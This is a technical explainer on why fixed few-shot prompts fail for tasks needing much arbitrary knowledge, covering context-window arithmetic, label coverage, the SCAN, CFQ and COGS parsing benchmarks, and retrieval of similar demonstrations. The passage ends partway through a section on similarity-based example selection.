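# Limits of fixed few-shot prompts: tasks whose required knowledge exceeds one context window

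## What a few-shot prompt contains and what limits its size

A few-shot prompt gives a language model some worked examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete. Language models are programs that predict how a text continues, and large ones do this well enough that they will usually answer the new case in the same manner as the examples. Developers use few-shot prompts to sort documents, translate, extract data and write database queries without retraining the model. In the simplest kind, the fixed prompt, the examples stay the same for every input. A dozen examples are often enough, but some tasks involve hundreds of categories, a vocabulary used only inside one company, or a long list of rules nobody could guess. For those tasks, a dozen examples leave out most of what the model needs to know.

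Suppose a bank wants to sort its customers' messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants to find out or get done. A very small prompt for the job could look like this:

```
Sort each message by intent.

My new card still hasn't come.            → card_arrival
Why did I pay a fee for taking out cash?  → cash_withdrawal_charge
Someone has stolen my wallet.             → lost_or_stolen_card
The machine kept my card.                 →
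```

Each of the three completed lines is a demonstration, a worked input-output pair. (Papers also call it an exemplar or a shot, hence "few-shot".) The last line is the input, and the model has to write what belongs after the arrow. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general pattern as *k* queries with their answers followed by one query without an answer, usually with separators in between and sometimes with instructions in front. The model does the new task from the material in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training. This is called in-context learning. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the task.

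None of the three labels in this prompt fits a card stuck in a cash machine. A good model can interpret the message and will probably write a sensible label, such as card_stuck_in_machine, but that answer is wrong if the bank's software uses card_swallowed. The prompt doesn't include the bank's name for this problem.

### What a demonstration supplies

A demonstration can convey several kinds of information at once, and a task may depend on only some of them. One is the output format, here a single lower-case label with underscores and no explanation, which one or two demonstrations are more or less enough to establish. Demonstrations also show label names, which make up part of the label space, the set of all outputs the task allows. Each demonstration shows only one label, so unless the instructions list the names, the prompt needs at least as many demonstrations as there are labels to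 show them all.

Demonstrations also show which label belongs with each input. This bank classifies a stolen wallet as a lost card, though someone could reasonably have filed it under fraud. Sometimes a demonstration contains a fact the model does not have. If the bank sells an account called Juniper and sends every complaint about it to a desk called T4, even a very capable model cannot work that out without having seen the bank's internal documents.

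Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much it matters that each input is paired with its correct label. They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, put 16 demonstrations in each prompt, and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the same label space, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Scores mostly fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, although ordinary training on such data would be hopeless. The pattern held in nearly all of 12 set-ups (six models, from 774 million to 175 billion weights, each run in two ways). Even demonstrations with entirely wrong labels generally produced better scores than no demonstrations. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had the largest drop, losing nearly 10 points in classification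 when every label was wrong.

Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores dropped by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label names with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. It had almost no effect when the researchers instead measured how well each candidate label predicted the input, a method in which the model never has to produce a label.

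Scores barely rose beyond about eight demonstrations, whether the labels were right or random. Min and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the format, the label names and the general look of the inputs from very little data, and that more examples mainly help it learn which label goes with which input. If the model can do without that pairing, more examples add little.

The model can do without the pairing because it has already learned the task, or something close to it, in training. These datasets covered things like sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech, which are common in training text. A few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify the task.

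### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave this idea a sharper form. They distinguish task recognition, in which the model works out from the demonstrations which familiar task it faces, from task learning, in which it picks up a pairing of inputs and labels it has not met before. The difference has an exact statement. Write *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ for the inputs and labels of the demonstrations, *x* for the new input and *y* for its label. Under recognition alone,

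*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ})

The model's prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired, so shuffling the labels would not change it.

Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities by testing 16 classification datasets with three kinds of prompt. The first had natural wording and correct labels. The second had random labels, as in Min's experiment, so that only recognition could help. The third had no wording that hinted at the task, and it replaced the label names with arbitrary symbols, such as numbers, paired consistently within each prompt, so a model could do well only by learning the pairing. They also redrew the assignment of symbols for every test case, because even "0" turned out to have a slightly negative association from the models' prior training.

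With random labels, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations, and neither a bigger model nor a longer prompt added much. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, whereas large ones kept improving. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with symbols as with ordinary prompts. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

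Most of Min's 2022 experiments used models of 13 billion weights or fewer, as Pan and colleagues point out, and the performance gap between correct and random labels widens as models grow. The conclusion that labels hardly matter was therefore partly a finding about models too small to learn from them. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, also found that labels matter. They tested this on two datasets, one with 64 intents and one with more than 25 emotions. Both correct pairing and meaningful label names mattered, to a degree that varied with the dataset. When they renamed the 64 intents "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, every model they tested got worse, though all of them still improved with more demonstrations at about the same rate as before.

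The two abilities are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which handles arbitrary symbols may be mapping them back onto concepts it already has, which looks much like a more advanced kind of recognition. A model that works out that 0 stands for "negative" has learned one new fact about a label, not what negative means, and their tasks had few labels. The Juniper account is different because the model has no existing concept to map T4 onto. There is also some evidence that the two abilities interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

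If a model already knows a task, a few demonstrations are enough to identify it, and more add little. But anything the model doesn't know and needs for the task has to be in the prompt, and then the size of the prompt starts to matter.

### The size constraint

Models measure text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and long words break up into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives about four characters per token as the rule of thumb for its Gemini models, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read and write in one call, and everything in the call has to share it:

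*I* + *k* · *L* + *x* + *y* ≤ *W*

Here *I* is the length of the instructions, *k* the number of demonstrations, *L* their average length, *x* the length of the new input, *y* the length of the output and *W* the window, all in tokens except *k*. For models that reason at length before they answer, *y* has to include the reasoning, which can be far longer than the answer. Solving for *k* gives the most demonstrations that can fit:

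*k* ≤ (*W* − *I* − *x* − *y*) / *L*

Milios and colleagues fit around 110 short customer requests into prompts of about 2,000 tokens, so each demonstration took about 18 tokens. Their banking dataset has 77 intents. One demonstration per intent takes about 1,400 tokens and fits, but two per intent take about 2,800 and do not. Another of their datasets has 150 intents, so a fixed 2,000-token prompt has to leave some of them without a demonstration, regardless of wording or order.

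Two thousand tokens was the standard in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning popular. By 2023 Meta's Llama 2 could take about 4,000. The leading models of late 2026 take around a million:

- Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The maker's own documentation, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives the same figure for the previous version, with at most 128,000 tokens of output.
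- GPT-6.2 Astra has 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to the software directory TrustList, in *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The same limits appear for its predecessor in the maker's documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.
- The Gemini 4 models have 1,048,576 tokens, shared by input and output, according to the guide site AI Toolbox. The maker's own guide, Google's *Long context*, gives 1 million or more for many Gemini models.

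Larger context windows have mostly solved the bank's space problem. Ten demonstrations for each of 77 intents take up about 14,000 tokens, or 1.5% of what GPT-6.2 Astra accepts as input, and the whole input could hold about 50,000 such demonstrations. Larger windows have also made many-shot prompting possible, which means putting hundreds or thousands of demonstrations in one prompt. But *L* varies enormously from task to task. If each demonstration is a contract of 10,000 tokens with its correct summary, only about 90 fit. That is too few to cover a task with 150 types of contract, which has the same space problem the bank had in 2023.

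### Fit, use and cost

A model can get nothing from half of a prompt that fits easily in its window, so one has to test whether added material helps as well as calculate whether it fits. Milios and colleagues compared two Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, on prompts of 20 demonstrations and on prompts that filled the 4,000-token window. (They picked the demonstrations separately for each message, so these were not fixed prompts.) The large model gained one to two and a half points from the fuller prompts in all six comparisons on intent datasets. The small model gained in three and stayed level or got worse in the others. On the bank messages, with five labelled examples per intent to pick from, the small model went from 86.4% to 85.9%, while the large one rose from 87.6% to 89.0%. Both models are old and small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence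 about a model of 2026, but they do show that filling the window doesn't always help.

Cost also limits the size of a prompt, because the prompt is billed on every call. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a prompt that fills the window costs about $8 for input alone. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same base price, but TrustList reports that the input price doubles for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A 900,000-token prompt then costs $14.40. That may be acceptable for a question someone asks once a month, but it is far too expensive for a bank that handles 100,000 messages a day. Even the 14,000-token prompt would cost the bank about $11,000 a day at the Fable price.

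Caching greatly reduces this cost. When many calls begin with exactly the same text, the provider can store its processing of that text and charge less for reusing it. Fable 5.2's cache reads cost $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal rate. This cuts the bank's $11,000 to about $280, not counting the messages themselves, the answers and the initial cost of storing the prompt. A fixed prompt suits caching because it never changes. Choosing a different set of demonstrations for each input, called per-input selection, loses most of the discount but allows a much shorter prompt. Sending 20 demonstrations at full price would also cost the bank a little under $300 a day.

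## Why some tasks need a dozen examples and others thousands

A prompt must supply the information a task requires, and tasks differ enormously in how much they require. SCAN, CFQ and COGS are all semantic parsing tasks, in which the model reads an English sentence and writes a formal expression with the same meaning. SCAN has such a small vocabulary that 14 demonstrations can show all of it, while CFQ and COGS contain far more that the model must be shown.

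### Simple commands

SCAN comes from Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, who wanted to know whether neural networks can combine familiar words in new ways. The input is a command in simplified English and the output is a list of moves:

```
jump thrice        → JUMP JUMP JUMP
jump left          → LTURN JUMP
jump around right  → RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP
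```

The input vocabulary has 13 words: five verbs (walk, run, jump, look, turn) and eight words that modify or join commands (left, right, opposite, around, twice, thrice, and, after). The output uses six actions. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, round this to about 20 words and 20 grammar rules. The grammar builds 20,910 different commands from these parts.

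A model that reads English can infer a lot of this. "Twice" has its usual meaning, and "run after walk" puts the walking first. The model can't infer that the action for turning left is called LTURN, or that "jump around right" means four quarter turns with a jump after each, rather than one spin in the air. But there are only a handful of such facts, and one demonstration can show two or three of them.

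*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a prompt of 14 demonstrations meant to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. Models then usually accepted only about 2,048 tokens, so the researchers shortened the moves by writing them in Python notation. The prompt achieved 99.7% accuracy.

The 14 demonstrations achieved this as part of a method called least-to-most prompting, which first splits a long command into shorter ones, using a separate prompt with 8 demonstrations. The model then translates the short commands one after another, and each answer is added to the prompt before the next command. With an ordinary prompt, the same model scored only 16.7% on a SCAN test of new combinations, according to the review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024). So a small vocabulary allows all the knowledge to fit in one prompt, but the model may still need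 help to apply it.

The number 14 also depends on the model's earlier training. Lake and Baroni trained small networks on SCAN from scratch. With about 210 different commands to learn from, their best all-round network got about 5% of new commands right. With twice as many it got 54%, and with about 840 it got 93%. Because those networks started with no English, they also had to learn what "twice" means. The language model had already learned that, so the prompt had much less to supply.

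### Database names

CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) is a much bigger task. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) generated 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each with a matching SPARQL query for Freebase, a public database of general facts. Even after they blanked out all the entities and properties, 34,921 different query patterns remained. By their count, CFQ takes 443 rules to generate and SCAN takes 38. They rebuilt SCAN and counted its rules more finely than Drozdov and colleagues did.

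This is about as easy as a CFQ question gets, with M0 standing in for a person's name:

```
Was M0 a screenwriter → select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}
```

A CFQ question may say "screenwriter" where the Freebase database has "film.writer", a name that was chosen arbitrarily. CFQ uses more than 50 such names for types (kinds of thing, such as a film editor) and relations (links between things, such as who directed what). Drozdov and colleagues first gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 only an instruction to translate English into SPARQL, with no demonstrations. It produced text that looked like SPARQL but got 0% of the questions right. In the terms of Pan and colleagues, the model recognised the task, but recognition alone was not enough to answer any question correctly.

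Some of the names are far worse than "film.writer", so Drozdov and colleagues replaced 52 of them with readable ones. They did this by hand, and it took about an hour:

```
ns:film.actor.film/ns:film.performance.film  → starred_in
ns:people.person.nationality                 → has_nationality
ns:film.film_art_director.films_art_directed → art_directed
```

Using readable names reduces how much the prompt has to show, and the query loses nothing because a program can put the original names back afterwards. A model would not guess the first identifier on the left from the words "starred in", and a single wrong character breaks the query, so the model has to see that identifier before it can use it. After seeing a few other readable names, it has a fair chance of writing "starred_in" without having been shown it.

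The model still makes mistakes with the new vocabulary. It sometimes wrote "sequel_of", a sensible name, but the vocabulary uses "has_sequel" and "has_prequel". The readable names are also inconsistent, since a director is linked to a film by "directed" but a cinematographer by "cinematographer_of". Renaming made most of the unguessable facts ones that the model will usually guess correctly, but the rest still require a demonstration or a list of names.

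Drozdov and colleagues also tested their changes to the data on T5-base, a smaller model that they fine-tuned on the full training set of nearly 96,000 examples. Its scores stayed within one or two points of the published ones. In a training set that large, every identifier appears many times, so a model can memorise even the unreadable ones. Readable names help a model that learns from a prompt because they give it information it would otherwise need more demonstrations to learn.

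CFQ's treatment of types is arbitrary, as its names are. Its queries leave out a type when a relation already implies it. For example, if someone portrayed a character, the query does not add that this person is an actor, even when the question uses the word "actor". Drozdov and colleagues found this so unnatural for a language model that they deleted such additions from the model's answers before marking them. Even so, in a test of 100 questions with an early version of their method, the most common error was an extra or missing type, which occurred in 24 answers.

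### Verbs

COGS looks like the easiest of the three for a language model, since it has no strange identifiers. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, made up simple English sentences about hedgehogs, cakes and professors and paired each with a logical form, a notation that spells out who did what to whom. The difficulty is in pairs like this one, written here in the compact notation that Drozdov and colleagues used:

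```
A melon froze.     → freeze ( theme = melon )
A champion smiled. → smile ( agent = champion )
```

Both sentences consist of a noun followed by a verb. But the champion does the smiling, which makes the champion the agent, whereas freezing happens to the melon, which makes it the theme. Linguists call verbs like "smile" unergative and verbs like "freeze" unaccusative. Kim and Linzen give the examples "The dog smiled" and "The lake froze". The noun's role depends on the verb, and they point out that a reader can't work it out from word order and grammar alone.

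Drozdov and colleagues write that the class of a verb is "difficult or impossible to determine" without a demonstration of it. This seems too strong when the subject is a lake or a melon. Ordinary knowledge of English is enough to tell that a lake doesn't freeze on purpose, and a large language model has that knowledge. The claim is much more convincing for other verbs in their own list of demonstrations. The pig in "A pig rolled" and the girl in "A girl floated" are themes, although pigs can roll on their own. The subjects of "A baby cooked" and "The goose baked" are agents, so the goose is doing the baking. A fluent speaker could argue for either reading in each case, but COGS accepts only one, and the model has to produce it.

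The subject of a sentence gives a partial clue to whether the verb is unergative or unaccusative. In COGS, unergative verbs have only living subjects, while unaccusative verbs have both living and nonliving ones. A verb whose subject is a melon must therefore be unaccusative, but one whose subject is a cobra could be either. COGS tests the ambiguous case with sentences such as "The cobra froze".

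COGS has 113 verbs by Kim and Linzen's count, though Drozdov and colleagues write of hundreds. For 62 of them, including verbs like "eat" and "cook" that can drop their object, a model must determine whether the subject is an agent or a theme. Drozdov and colleagues collected one demonstration for each of these verbs. The subject is an agent in 41 demonstrations and a theme in 21, so a model that always answered "agent" would be right for about two-thirds of the verbs. A prompt with a dozen demonstrations leaves the model to classify the other 50 verbs without an example.

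### What a model can guess

The three tasks differ in how much arbitrary knowledge they contain. Knowledge is guessable if the model would get it right from the instructions and a few demonstrations of other cases. It is arbitrary if someone chose it and could as easily have chosen something else. A rough test is how well a well-read stranger would do the task on their first day at work. The stranger would handle "twice" and "The lake froze" without help, hesitate over the goose, and be unable to work out "ns:film.performance.film".

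If a task has *A* arbitrary facts and each demonstration shows *m* of them that no other demonstration shows, the prompt needs at least

*k* = *A* / *m*

demonstrations. This is a floor, because a model may need to see a fact more than once, or may need several examples to see where one label ends and the next begins. In a classification task with unguessable labels, *m* is 1 and *A* is the number of labels.

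*A* depends on more than the task. A model with better English needs fewer facts, and readable names cut the number for any model, as does a change in how the program reads the model's output. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses constrained decoding, in which the software lets the model write only valid labels. The model then can't misspell or invent a label, so it has less to learn about names from the demonstrations. The paper also tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B without this restriction on Clinic-150, a collection of short requests with about 150 intents. As the number of demonstrations rose from 50 to 3,000, the two models produced fewer invalid labels, even after accuracy had levelled off, so at least some of what the models learned from those demonstrations was which labels exist.

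### Counting the demonstrations

Suppose a task has *N* equally frequent labels and the model can guess none of them. A developer who picks one demonstration for each label needs *N* demonstrations. Covering every label takes many more if the developer draws demonstrations at random from a pool of labelled examples, because some labels repeat before others appear.

How many more is a classic problem in probability, usually told with collectable coupons in cereal boxes. The first draw always shows a new label. Once *j* labels have appeared, the chance that the next draw shows a new one is (*N* − *j*)/*N*, so the average wait for a new one is *N*/(*N* − *j*) draws. Adding up the waits from *j* = 0 to *j* = *N* − 1 gives

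*N* (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*)

draws on average before every label has appeared. Most of the waiting comes at the end. The last missing label alone takes *N* draws on average. If the developer stops earlier, after *n* draws, each label has a chance of

(1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ

of still being unseen, which is also the average share of labels the prompt lacks. Coverage, the share of what the inputs require that the demonstrations show, is 1 minus this number.

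Bertsch and colleagues give the figures needed to apply this to Clinic-150 and to Banking-77, the set of bank messages with 77 intents. The comparison uses Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens and leaves out the instructions and the new message, which would add a little to the totals.

| | Banking-77 | Clinic-150 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 77 | 151 |
| Average tokens per demonstration | 27.4 | 22.3 |
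| One demonstration for each label | 2,110 tokens | 3,370 tokens |
| Average random draws to see every label | 379 | 845 |
| The same in tokens | 10,400 | 18,850 |
| Demonstrations that fit in 4,096 tokens | 149 | 183 |
| Labels missing if that many are random | 11 of 77 | 45 of 151 |

(A bank message here takes 27.4 tokens, half as many again as the 18 or so in the prompts of Milios and colleagues. Bertsch and colleagues count the formatting around each example as well.)

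One example per label fits in the window for both tasks, but randomly chosen examples would fill, on average, two and a half windows before covering every label in Banking-77 and more than four and a half in Clinic-150. A random prompt that exactly fills one window lacks about 14% of the labels in Banking-77 and 30% in Clinic-150. A model that could not guess the missing labels would therefore reach at most about 86% and 70% accuracy. Real models do guess many of these names, so these limits are worst cases rather than predictions.

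Because random draws vary, a developer would need about 560 demonstrations, or some 15,400 tokens, for a 95% chance of seeing all 77 labels in Banking-77. Compared with the average for random drawing, choosing one demonstration per label shortens the prompt by a factor of nearly five for Banking-77 and more than five for Clinic-150. The examples in the pool are already labeled, so there is little reason to choose a fixed prompt at random. The random count matters more for tasks like COGS, where the prompt must cover verbs inside the sentences and nobody has sorted the pool by verb.

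A window of a million tokens holds 40,000 demonstrations of 25 tokens each. That is enough for one example of each of 40,000 labels. If the examples are drawn at random, it is enough, on average, to cover every label in a set of about 4,450. A retailer that sorts messages by product and has 100,000 products in its catalogue exceeds both limits.

### Rare labels

Labels are rarely equally common. A bank's customers report lost cards every few minutes and an obscure transfer problem once a month. A label that makes up a share *p* of the pool takes 1/*p* draws on average to appear once, so one that makes up a thousandth of the pool takes an average of a thousand draws.

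Frequencies, especially those of words, often follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If the 77 banking labels followed it, the rarest would make up one in 379 examples. Finding that one label would then take 379 draws on average, the same number needed to find all 77 labels if they were equally frequent.

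A random prompt that fills the old 4,096-token window with 149 demonstrations would lack about 31 of the 77 labels if their frequencies follow Zipf's law, compared with 11 if the labels are equally frequent. The share of messages whose label is missing is about 14% in both cases, because the labels missing under Zipf's law are mostly rare. Overall accuracy would therefore barely differ between the two cases. Under Zipf's law, however, the losses would fall on the rare labels, which may well include the ones where a mistake would do a bank the most harm.

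Some verbs in COGS are rare by design, even among its 24,155 training examples, because Kim and Linzen's sentence generator picks the words within each class of noun or verb according to Zipf's law. Drozdov and colleagues drew 1,000 random examples as their demonstration pool for CFQ, but they chose the COGS examples by hand because a random sample of reasonable size would have missed some of the rare verbs. The COGS pool held 89 demonstrations, 62 for individual verbs and 27 for the different types of verb phrase.

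### Combinations of parts

A database query has several parts, so one demonstration can show several facts at once, whereas a message to a bank has only one label. If each CFQ question uses four of the 52 names, 13 well-chosen demonstrations could show every name once. Random demonstrations would take around 60, and with 15 of them, about 16 names would be missing.

Drozdov and colleagues tested something very close to that last case. They normally picked demonstrations for each question from a pool of 1,000, a method that solved most of CFQ. When they cut the pool to 15, nearly every question got the same demonstrations, so the prompt was in effect fixed. Accuracy fell, and they note that many relations then did not appear in the prompt. This is good evidence against a small random prompt, but it doesn't show that 13 carefully designed demonstrations would fail.

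But 13 might not be enough, because the model also has to combine the parts. Keysers and colleagues call the basic parts atoms and the ways of putting them together compounds. They divided CFQ so that the training and test questions used the same atoms, about equally often, in compounds as different as possible. Then they trained three kinds of neural network on about 96,000 examples. All three scored above 97% with an ordinary random division, but only between 15% and 19% with the new division, even though they had seen every part many times in training.

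Kim and Linzen found the same thing on COGS. Their networks got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16% to 35% of those that required a new combination. When the training data showed each key word in 100 sentences instead of one, the average score of their Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on these new combinations rose from 35% to 63%. All of that gain came from new combinations of familiar words and familiar sentence structures. Accuracy on new structures, such as sentences with more nested clauses than any in training, stayed at or near zero.

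How well a model combines parts therefore makes an enormous difference to how many demonstrations it needs. The 52 names form 1,326 pairs, 22,100 triples and 270,725 sets of four. A demonstration with four names contains six pairs, four triples and one set of four. At a rough 100 tokens per demonstration, the smallest conceivable prompts are these:

| The model needs to have seen | Demonstrations | Tokens |
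|---|---|---|
| every name | 13 | 1,300 |
| every pair of names | 221 | 22,100 |
| every triple | 5,525 | 552,500 |
| every set of four | 270,725 | 27 million |

A model that combines names freely needs a prompt small enough for a 2020 context window, while one that had to see every set of four names together would need about 27 windows of a million tokens each. The networks of 2019 and 2020 were small and trained from scratch, so they are a poor guide to where a current language model falls on this scale. The SCAN result suggests that even in 2022 a large model needed to see only the parts, provided that the method led it through combining them step by step.

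### Comparison with an optimal learner

All these counts measure whether a fact appears in the prompt. Many tasks also require the model to estimate something, such as the boundary between an urgent complaint and an ordinary one, from examples that each carry a little noisy information. Performance on these tasks depends on how efficiently the model uses each example, which is hard to measure for a real language model because nobody knows how well the best possible learner would do on the same examples.

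*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) gets around this with artificial tasks for which the best possible learner is known. Each task is based on a wavy curve, the sum of a constant and up to 10 pairs of sine and cosine waves with random weights. A demonstration consists of a number *x* and the curve's value there, *y*, with slight noise added. After some demonstrations, the model has to predict *y* for a new *x*. The prompt doesn't include the number of waves, so the model has to estimate how complicated the curve is as well as where it runs.

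Joo and Klabjan used a small Transformer with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained it only on curves of this sort, with prompts of up to 50 demonstrations, and tested it with up to 100. They did this for nine versions of the task with different amounts of signal and noise. The optimal learner was Bayesian model averaging, a statistical method that fits the best curve for each possible number of waves, then averages the predictions, weighted by how probable each number is given the data. Because it uses the exact process that generates the tasks, no other method can have a lower average error.

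Joo and Klabjan compared how many demonstrations the Transformer and the optimal learner needed to reach each level of accuracy. At modest levels, which took 19 demonstrations on average, the Transformer needed at most 10% more than the optimal learner. At higher levels it needed about 20% more, and near its best accuracy about 45% more, which they round to 1.5 times. Three standard statistical methods that pick a single number of waves did worse than the Transformer with few demonstrations and better with many. At the highest accuracy levels in that comparison, the Transformer missed the target in about a fifth of cases even with three times as many demonstrations as the best of these methods.

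The explanation Joo and Klabjan offer starts by splitting the avoidable error in two. One part is the error that even the optimal learner makes because it has seen only *t* demonstrations, and this shrinks as *t* grows. The other is the gap between the Transformer and the optimal learner, which in their measurements stopped shrinking after a few demonstrations. In a simplified version, the first part is *C*/√*t* and the gap is a constant *ε*. To get the error down to *q*, the optimal learner needs *C*²/*q*² demonstrations and the Transformer needs

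*C*² / (*q* − *ε*)²

With *C* = 1 and *ε* = 0.02, the optimal learner needs 25 demonstrations to reach an error of 0.2, and the Transformer needs 31. An error of 0.1 takes 100 and about 156, and an error of 0.05 takes 400 and about 1,111. The Transformer never reaches 0.02. A small fixed gap adds few demonstrations when other errors are large, but many when they are small.

Joo and Klabjan then prove that, if such a gap persists, the number of extra demonstrations must grow as the accuracy target rises, except under conditions they consider rare. They conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. The proof doesn't quite support that, because it assumes the gap persists and doesn't derive this from how Transformers work. The evidence that it persists comes from the experiment. Larger models (up to three times the size in layers, heads and width) and longer training prompts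 (up to 200 demonstrations) narrowed the gap, but it still did not close as demonstrations accumulated. This is suggestive, though even the largest model was tiny by 2026 standards. Reaching the highest accuracy levels also typically took more than the 50 demonstrations the model had trained with, so unfamiliar prompt lengths may explain some of the 45%, but they can't explain all of it, because the inefficiency had already begun to show within 50.

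Multiplying the 2,110 tokens for Banking-77 by 1.45 would be a mistake, because even the optimal learner would need the label names in the prompt. The ratio applies only to the demonstrations beyond that minimum, which show what each label covers. Even for those, the figure can't simply be carried over to a language model sorting bank messages. Unlike Joo and Klabjan's Transformer, the language model hasn't practised on thousands of tasks of exactly the kind it faces, which could make it less efficient. But it already knows a great deal about banks and customers, so it could need far fewer demonstrations. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that nobody can show precisely how far such results apply to large models, but argue that findings from similarly simplified settings have held up surprisingly well. The pattern they found, near-optimal use of the first dozen or two demonstrations and poorer use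 of later ones, is more likely to carry over than any of the numbers.

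## Selecting the examples most similar to each input

A fixed prompt for COGS has to show 62 verbs, but no single sentence uses more than a few of them, and each message to the bank has only one of 77 labels. A prompt that can change with each input only has to contain what that input requires. The usual method is to retrieve the stored examples most similar to the new input.

### The retrieval pipeline

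1. Store labelled examples in a demonstration pool. For the bank, these would be old messages with the labels its staff gave them.
2. Score every example in the pool for its similarity to the new input.
3. Keep the *M* examples with the highest scores.
4. Put them in order, usually with the most similar either first or last.
5. Build the prompt from the instructions, the chosen examples with their labels, and the new input.
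6. Call the model.

The first step happens once, and the others happen for every input. The score normally compares the new input with the examples' inputs, because the new input has no label yet. In the simplest version, all *M* retrieved examples go into the prompt. Some methods retrieve more than they need and use a slower, better score to narrow them down.

The methods differ mainly in how they score similarity. Luo and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on retrieved demonstrations and note that most methods compare the words or meaning of the example and the input. Fewer compare structure, which is hard to extract from the input alone in many tasks.

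### Word overlap and embeddings

BM25 (short for Best Match 25) is a search-engine formula from the 1990s. It adds up a contribution from each word *t* of the new input *x* that also occurs in a stored example *d*:

BM25(*x*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) · *f* (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ (1 − *b* + *b* · *len* / *avg*))

IDF(*t*) = ln( (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) + 1 )

Here *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in the example, *len* is the example's length in words, *avg* is the average length in the pool, *N* is the number of examples in the pool and *n* is the number that contain *t*. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives 1.5 and 0.75 as typical values of the constants *k*₁ and *b*. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. The rest of the formula gives each repetition of a word less weight than the one before and corrects for length. BM25 search is fast because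 it uses an inverted index, which, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) explains, lists for each word the texts that contain it.

The other common score uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a text, and good encoders give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

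cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose the new message is "The machine kept my card" and a pool of 1,000 messages includes these:

```
The machine charged my card twice. → transaction_charged_twice
An ATM swallowed my debit card.    → card_swallowed
```

Suppose "the" occurs in 600 of the messages, "my" in 500, "card" in 400 and "machine" in only 20. Their IDF values are then 0.51, 0.69, 0.92 and 3.89. Both stored messages have six words. If that is also the average length, the fraction in the formula equals 1 for any word that occurs once, and the score is the sum of the IDF values. The message about the double charge contains all four words and scores 6.01. The message about the swallowed card contains only two of them, "my" and "card", and scores 1.61. BM25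 therefore ranks the message about the wrong problem first, mostly because of the word "machine".

A simplified encoder might embed each message as only three numbers, which stand for trapped cards, money and cash machines. (Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.) The new message might be (3, 0, 2), the double-charge example (0, 3, 2) and the swallowed-card example (3, 1, 2). The new message's cosine similarity is 0.31 with the double charge and 0.96 with the swallowed card, so the right example ranks first.

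*Meta-Sel* (2026) lists this kind of accidental word overlap among the reasons a demonstration can do harm. But word overlap is also useful for matching rare terms. In a complaint about the bank's Juniper account, "Juniper" has a very high IDF, whereas a general-purpose encoder that wasn't trained on text about the product may place the complaint next to those about any other account. *Latent Terms* (2026) describes BM25 as still surprisingly competitive with neural methods, and for private vocabulary it is probably the safer default.

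### Similar examples against random ones

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, made the first systematic test of embedding similarity for choosing demonstrations. They had noticed that GPT-3's accuracy varied with the choice of demonstrations, from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random draws on a set of film-review sentences. They first tested GPT-3 on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, using as demonstrations either the 10 nearest questions in the pool, with their answers, or the 10 farthest. GPT-3 answered 46% correctly with the nearest and 31% with the farthest.

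They then compared the nearest demonstrations with random ones on five datasets. One encoder was RoBERTa-large, a general model, and the others were versions of it trained further on related tasks.

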